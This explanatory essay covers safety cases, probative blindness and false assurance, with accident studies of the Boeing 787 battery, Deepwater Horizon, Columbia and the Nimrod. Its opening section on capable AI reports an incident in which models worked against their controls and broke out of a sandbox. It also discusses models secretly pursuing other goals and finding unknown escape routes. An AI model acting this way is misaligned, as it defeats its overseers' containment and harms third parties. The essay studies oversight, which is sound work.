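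### Whether anyone can define the system and its hazards

The review treats a missing system definition as something the developer could supply. Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at York, doubts that it is so simple. Long's *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in *agent foundations*, the study of the basic theory of goal-directed systems.

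Safety engineers begin by drawing a *system boundary*, which usually encloses what the designer controls. Nobody addresses some risks the designer is responsible for if the boundary is too small, and the designer has to answer for things nobody in the company can control if it is too large. Engineers then specify the operating conditions. They usually concentrate on harm from intended use rather than from attacks.

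The break-in at Hugging Face shows how awkward these steps become. A boundary around the sandbox would have excluded the research infrastructure and the other company's computers, where the damage occurred, but extending it to everything a capable model might reach could include much of the internet. Focusing on intended use also fails, because the models were working against their controls, as an attacker would.

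Hazards are hard to define for a similar reason. An engineer can define an insulin pump's hazard as a flow above a certain rate and then measure the flow. "The model is secretly pursuing a different goal" also describes a state that could lead to harm, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it, or even on what it means for a neural network to have a goal.

Long's objection is strongest against claims about a model's aims. It is weaker against a claim that a training computer has no internet connection, because engineers can check that with ordinary methods. A developer can therefore make a limited case for containment without first settling what a goal is. That case weakens as models get better at finding routes out the engineers did not know about.

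Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also argue that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known failures, and that modern AI often lacks all three. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not be told when that model changes. They propose a more practical response, a set of reusable templates that prompt authors to specify the type of claim, the reasoning and the kinds of evidence.

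They add four patterns for recurring problems: abilities that emerge during testing, the lack of a correct answer to compare with, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. A template for a changing system can prompt an author to say which updates require new tests. This makes Long's questions harder to overlook but doesn't answer them, because the author still has to work out which updates are dangerous.

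The case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where there is often no agreed correct score. One way to argue that such a system is safe is to claim that it adds no risk compared with the existing human process. Suppose that two human panels disagree about 10% of tenders, and that the AI disagrees with a panel about 8%. The AI then looks no less consistent than a second panel would be. But it could still be less fair if most of its disagreements put small firms at a disadvantage, so whoever writes the safety case also has to compare who loses from the errors. The government can define the system, list the people affected and reverse a bad decision, which makes this a much easier test of the templates than a frontier model in training.

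## When assurance fails to reveal danger

Engineers can run a test, report the result honestly and become more confident in a system, even though the test had little chance of exposing the fault that later causes an accident. Rae and Alexander call this *probative blindness*, which occurs when an activity gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. It is one of the main sources of false assurance.

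The term applies to one activity, carried out by particular people on a particular occasion, not to a whole technique. A fault tree may expose a weakness in one project and miss one in the next. People must also expect to learn something about safety from the activity. The term doesn't cover a poster that reminds staff to wear helmets, because nobody expects to learn about risk from it. The confidence that matters is that of whoever makes decisions about the design or operation. A tester's doubts don't reduce that confidence if they never reach the manager who approves the flight.

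In practice, Rae and Alexander look for activities that left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. This isn't enough, because a good test of a safe system also leaves people believing it is safe. A reviewer has to ask whether a dangerous system would have produced a different result (the evidence test) and whether anyone would have accepted that result.

### Looking for blindness in four accidents

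Rae and Alexander studied the Boeing 787 battery failures of 2013, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion of 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. They used the official reports to list the safety activities that came before each accident, then tried to explain each activity's failure in some other way:

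- Nobody actually did it.
- It alerted people to the danger, but they did not respond effectively.
- Nobody intended it to reveal danger.
- It had nothing to do with the cause of the accident.

They classified an activity as probatively blind only if none of these explanations fitted. They then sorted the blind activities by what had gone wrong. Some analysts missed or underestimated a hazard. Others found a problem but blamed the test. Some managers examined bad news more critically than good news, and some doubts disappeared as results passed from analysts to managers.

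The method works only in hindsight, because investigators need an accident to know which danger each activity should have revealed. Rae and Alexander also accepted the official reports' explanations of what caused what, and assumed that people had acted reasonably on their beliefs, since an honest mistake and negligence can look the same from actions alone. Because they studied only projects that had accidents, their work shows that blind activities happen and what they look like, but not how common they are or how much they raise the risk.

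### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. In each case one cell short-circuited internally and overheated, and the heat spread to other cells. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the 787 fleet.

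Boeing had considered this kind of short circuit. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US accident investigators' report on the Boston fire, the company's safety assessment assumed that only the faulty cell would release smoke and that the heat would not spread. The main evidence was a single documented test from November 2006. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and released smoke, but the neighbouring cells did not fail.

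GS Yuasa had used a preproduction battery at the normal temperature of the aircraft's equipment bay. The battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C. Its metal case was also not electrically grounded, as it would be in the aircraft. After the two incidents, NTSB and JTSB, its Japanese counterpart, arranged nail tests in other conditions:

| Test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did other cells fail? |
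|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigation | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigation | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigation | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| US investigation | 70°C | No | Yes, all of them |

In these tests, either a grounded case or a high temperature was enough for the failure to spread. The 2006 test had neither, so a dangerous battery could easily pass it. The JTSB explains that in the aircraft, current flowed through the battery box and caused arcing inside it, which helped destroy the remaining cells.

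There had been warnings during development. In November 2006 a test battery caught fire while charging at another supplier's building, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one more cell. In July 2009 a cell overheated and vented during a test of the electrical system. Engineers redesigned the battery after each event, mainly to protect it against charging faults, but still assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell. A Boeing representative later cited the 2009 event as evidence for that assumption, because the other cells had survived. The NTSB replied that the test had not been designed to find out whether a failure would spread.

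GS Yuasa also inspected finished cells with CT scans, which use X-rays to image the inside, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. NTSB found that the scans were too coarse to show individual layers of the windings, so small pieces of metal and wrinkles could go unnoticed. The low rejection rate was therefore weak evidence that few cells had defects. When investigators scanned the cells of five batteries in more detail, they found wrinkled windings. Such defects can cause short circuits, although NTSB could not establish what had caused the one in Boston.

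Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. Rae and Alexander give the prediction as less than once in 10 billion hours, but NTSB's figure is the more reliable one, since NTSB examined Boeing's assessment directly and describes a design requirement of the same size. Both incidents happened before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. The observed rate was therefore at least one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Had the prediction been right, the expected number of incidents would have been

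52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more would have been about 0.0052² / 2, or 1 in 74,000.

The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. That may have been enough data to estimate the failure rate in industrial use. If all the cells had run continuously for two years, the earlier rule for clean test runs would have supported a rate of one failure in 10 million hours for an eight-cell battery. But the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing industrial use with use in an aircraft, where cells also go through repeated changes of pressure. Data from more industrial cells would have made the estimate more precise but would not have shown whether it applied to aircraft.

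Several organisations reviewed this evidence. GS Yuasa supplied it to Thales, which designed the power system that included the battery. Boeing used their analyses in its own assessment, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the result. Each approval made the conclusion look better supported, although nobody had repeated the nail test in harsher conditions. The NTSB found that Boeing's assessment did not identify the one-cell assumption as an assumption, so a reviewer could easily miss it. The NTSB thinks that if Boeing had considered the effects of a spreading failure, reviewers would probably have demanded more tests or a battery installation that could withstand one.

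Boeing later enclosed the battery in stainless steel, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Boeing also tried to make short circuits rarer and stop them from spreading, but the enclosure should protect the aircraft even if the whole battery fails.

### Deepwater Horizon and Columbia

The nail test gave a reassuring result because its conditions were too mild. The test on Deepwater Horizon did detect the danger. To check whether a cement barrier was keeping oil and gas out of the well, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again. It rose in each of the first three attempts, as it would if the barrier were leaking.

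The crew decided instead that pressure in the surrounding pipe was squeezing the drill pipe, which they called a "bladder effect". They then ran the test on a smaller pipe connected to the well. The pressure there stayed low, and they accepted this as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out that day, killing 11 people.

Rae and Alexander call this repetition "double dipping". Suppose a leaking well has a 10% chance of appearing to pass a single test. If the crew runs the test four times and accepts any pass, and the results are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Repeating a test is reasonable if the test equipment was faulty, but the crew needs separate evidence of the fault.

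At NASA, reviews of foam strikes on the space shuttle relied on earlier reviews, so each successful landing and each acceptance of the risk made the next acceptance easier to justify. The original design requirement was that no debris should come off the shuttle's external fuel tank, but foam came off on the first flight. On a flight in 1983, a large piece from the tank's left bipod ramp struck the shuttle's heat shield. Before the next flight, reviewers discussed how to repair the damage but not whether it would happen again. After a later foam strike caused the largest area of tile damage so far, reviewers recorded it as an "accepted risk".

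Two missions before Columbia's last launch, the foam ramp came off again. Slides for the following mission gave a 99% probability of no foam loss from that area. The calculation left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, and counted flights without a record as flights without a loss. Rae and Alexander name four flights on which the left ramp came off. Even if the ramp survived every flight on which nobody checked, four losses in about 111 missions is a rate of 3.6%. Investigators later put the probability of a loss at 10%.

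On Columbia's last flight, foam hit the left wing during launch. Engineers modelled the damage with a program called Crater, which predicted that the damage could be dangerous. But they were using Crater far outside its validated range and believed that it overestimated damage, so they judged the damage acceptable. They were not confident in this judgement and asked for photographs of the wing, but nobody passed the request on. The version of the analysis that reached the mission's managers omitted most of the uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

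Safety work can make people less aware of a danger. In February 2009, industry representatives told Australian officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops and hired consultants, but the final risk register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers later died, two of them electrocuted by metal staples driven through foil.

Rae and Alexander suggest that these failures share some organisational causes, such as an existing belief that the system was safe, or the embarrassment or expense that finding a problem would have caused. Most tests and analyses are meant both to investigate safety and to demonstrate it, but in a large project with a fixed deadline, demonstrating it can become the only purpose. Rae and Alexander present these causes as hypotheses, and add that the same conditions exist in many organisations that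 work with dangerous systems.

### The Nimrod safety case

None of these activities had to be part of a formal safety case, but the British Nimrod aircraft XV230 had one. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the fuselage. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the crew could not reach that part of the aircraft and that no automatic extinguisher covered it.

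Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, a defence company, had produced the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case was the best opportunity to find the aircraft's serious design flaws, and that people working with proper care would have found the fire risk and avoided the accident. He made this judgement with hindsight, but there had been an earlier warning. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, and Haddon-Cave described this incident as a missed "wake up call".

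The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Rae and Alexander quote a pre-accident description of the project, in which the aim was to produce evidence for the organisation's existing "high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. But by 2005 the aircraft was old and extensively modified, so its early decades of flight were weak evidence of its current condition.

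The safety case also looked more complete than it was. According to the inquiry summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. Open hazards are normal in unfinished work, but they become dangerous when people treat the work as finished, because nobody then has a reason to return to them.

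Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". According to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and agreed on a new approach to safety cases. Rae and Alexander think that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but agree that people search differently when their task is to find risk rather than to show safety. A new name alone would not have helped the Nimrod team, who could have written a risk case while still assuming that the aircraft was safe.

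### Leveson's criticisms and the replies

The Nimrod safety case may have been a poor application of a sound method, or the method itself may have encouraged the failure. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main criticisms are that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, that people write them after the design is finished, and that they replace safety work with paperwork. Hawkins notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

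Writing a safety case after the design is finished is bad practice. Researchers who developed the method in the 1990s and 2000s insisted that a safety case should grow with the system, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject the claim that people only ever write safety cases at the end. But the practice is common, and it can be unavoidable for old equipment. A safety case for an aircraft that has flown for 30 years can't influence the original design, though it can still lead to repairs and restrictions.

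The paperwork criticism also mainly concerns bad practice. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that most of Leveson's conclusions are sensible, but that experienced practitioners already know about these problems and mature regimes such as the UK's have mostly dealt with them. The Nimrod safety case fits this reply, because Britain's military regime was young at the time. But Britain's nuclear regime is the oldest of all, and in 2025 a government taskforce still had to recommend that nuclear safety cases should not be paper exercises. A regulator who approves systems mainly by reading documents gives companies a reason to improve the documents, and experience alone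 doesn't seem to remove that incentive.

Confirmation bias is a more serious objection to the method itself, because whoever writes a safety case usually starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that it is extremely hard, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free from this bias. Leveson also worries that a regulator who reads the argument may adopt the writer's way of thinking instead of trying to prove the argument wrong.

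Defenders of safety cases reply that other kinds of certification are also prone to confirmation bias. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from this bias if it is such a big problem. The 787 battery suggests that they sometimes do. Boeing's representatives and FAA engineers reviewed the battery's safety assessment under aviation rules, and none of them challenged the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell. This supports the defenders' point, but it also shows that the bias can do serious damage.

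Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that its writer works closely with between six and twelve professional assessors and sees no difference in how they approach the two kinds of certification. That experience is useful, but people find it hard to notice a bias their colleagues share. An engineer who had worked on a railway project agreed that confirmation bias is a natural failing and common under every kind of regulation. On that three-year, 50-person project, the safety case helped the team keep track of hazards as staff came and went.

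The method can include safeguards against the bias, such as the recorded doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend and the challenges in Hawkins's method. These safeguards work only if someone has the time, knowledge and independence to raise a serious doubt. A team can record 50 trivial doubts, answer all of them and leave its main assumption unexamined. Arguing for a conclusion therefore carries a risk of bias that good practice can reduce but probably not remove.

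### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nobody has shown convincingly whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have all worked on safety cases at the University of York, call the evidence for their value weak. They found little serious research into whether organisations would do more good by spending the money and effort on something else. They consider reports about successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, little more than detailed anecdotes.

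The most relevant work they found was a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. It lists seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, a broader term that covers safety cases. For example, supporters claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and organise information more effectively. Practitioners were often positive, but the interviews recorded their opinions of their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic testing.

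Favourable opinions are especially weak evidence here, because even a probatively blind activity makes people feel more confident. An engineer who has just finished a well-organised but mistaken safety case may sincerely report that it was valuable. Practitioners can give better evidence about costs and difficulties. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms from researchers and practitioners, including a lack of guidance on building a good argument and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

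A direct comparison of accident rates would need a very large amount of operating data. Suppose that similar systems have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and that safety cases halve this rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group, or 1,000 systems running for 47 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The groups would also have to be alike in every other important way. Organisations that write good safety cases may also have better engineers, and few companies would pay to assure the same system twice.

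Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to study each step in how a safety case is supposed to work. One theory is that writing the argument helps engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards, so they control those failures better and fewer dangerous events follow. A rival theory is that the safety case takes time away from more useful work. Researchers could interview and observe engineers to see which happens, without waiting decades for accidents.

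They sketched a study that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the usual documents for aircraft software. They suggested that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to a conventional braking system, because engineers already understand it well, but might prevent accidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself. They had not carried out the study and doubted that industry would pay for it. Another participant in the 2014 discussion suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers notice and whether an explicit argument makes weaknesses easier or harder to find. These could be much cheaper, since researchers could plant the same errors in two versions of a document and count how many each group of reviewers finds.

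Most other safety methods have the same lack of evidence. Rae and Alexander report that researchers have seldom measured how well hazard analysis techniques work, and that the few results vary greatly with who does the analysis. Anyone who wants to replace safety cases with detailed rules or another kind of analysis therefore has to defend that choice too. Until better evidence exists, a regulator has good reason to ask for a clear argument, because it gives reviewers something specific to criticise. But the regulator should not treat the existence of a safety case as evidence that the risk is low.

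### Warning signs for a reviewer

Rae and Alexander warn that the mechanisms they describe are visible only after an accident and are not meant for spotting blindness as it happens. The signs below are therefore reasons to ask for more evidence and don't prove that a system is dangerous.

**Someone has explained away a failed result.** The reviewer should ask for every test the team ran, including those it declared invalid, and for the pass criteria and the date the team set them. An explanation such as the bladder effect is a new claim and needs its own test. The reviewer can also ask whether the team would have questioned the equipment if the result had been good. If the team inspected the pressure gauge after two failures but not after a pass, it was applying a stricter standard to bad results.

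**No safety activity has ever changed the design.** If each review or analysis had an independent 20% chance of prompting a change, a project with 20 of them would have only about a 1% chance of finishing them all with its design unchanged. The design may have been unusually good, but the reviewer should find out whether the activities could have detected a fault, for example by having someone plant one. Even a long list of changes doesn't show that the team has questioned its assumptions. Engineers redesigned the 787 battery twice after failures in testing but never dropped the mistaken assumption. The reviewer should choose the most important claims and ask what findings have made the team doubt them.

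**The evidence comes from another version, use or phase.** The 787 assessment relied on industrial cells and a preproduction battery, and the Nimrod team relied on decades of flying. Such evidence can be useful, but the author should list the differences between the system tested and the system in use, and explain why each one does not matter. If nobody can explain why a difference does not matter, it is a good choice for the next test. For the nail test, even a short list would have included the temperature and the ungrounded case.

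**Several approvals can depend on the same piece of evidence.** A reviewer who sees four signatures should trace the claim back to the measurements that support it. If all four organisations relied on the same nail test, three of the signatures add opinions about that test but no new measurements. Further review is more useful if the reviewer repeats the test or uses a different method.

Contracts, schedules and early drafts can reveal that the conclusion came before the analysis. The contract may describe the purpose of the work as confirming that the system is safe, or the schedule may allow two weeks for the hazard analysis and none for redesign. An early draft may contain the final conclusion, with gaps where the results will go. Writing the claim first is normal in a safety case, as long as the results can still overturn it. The reviewer can ask the team which result would have stopped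 the project, who would have made that decision, and when that person last stopped a project.
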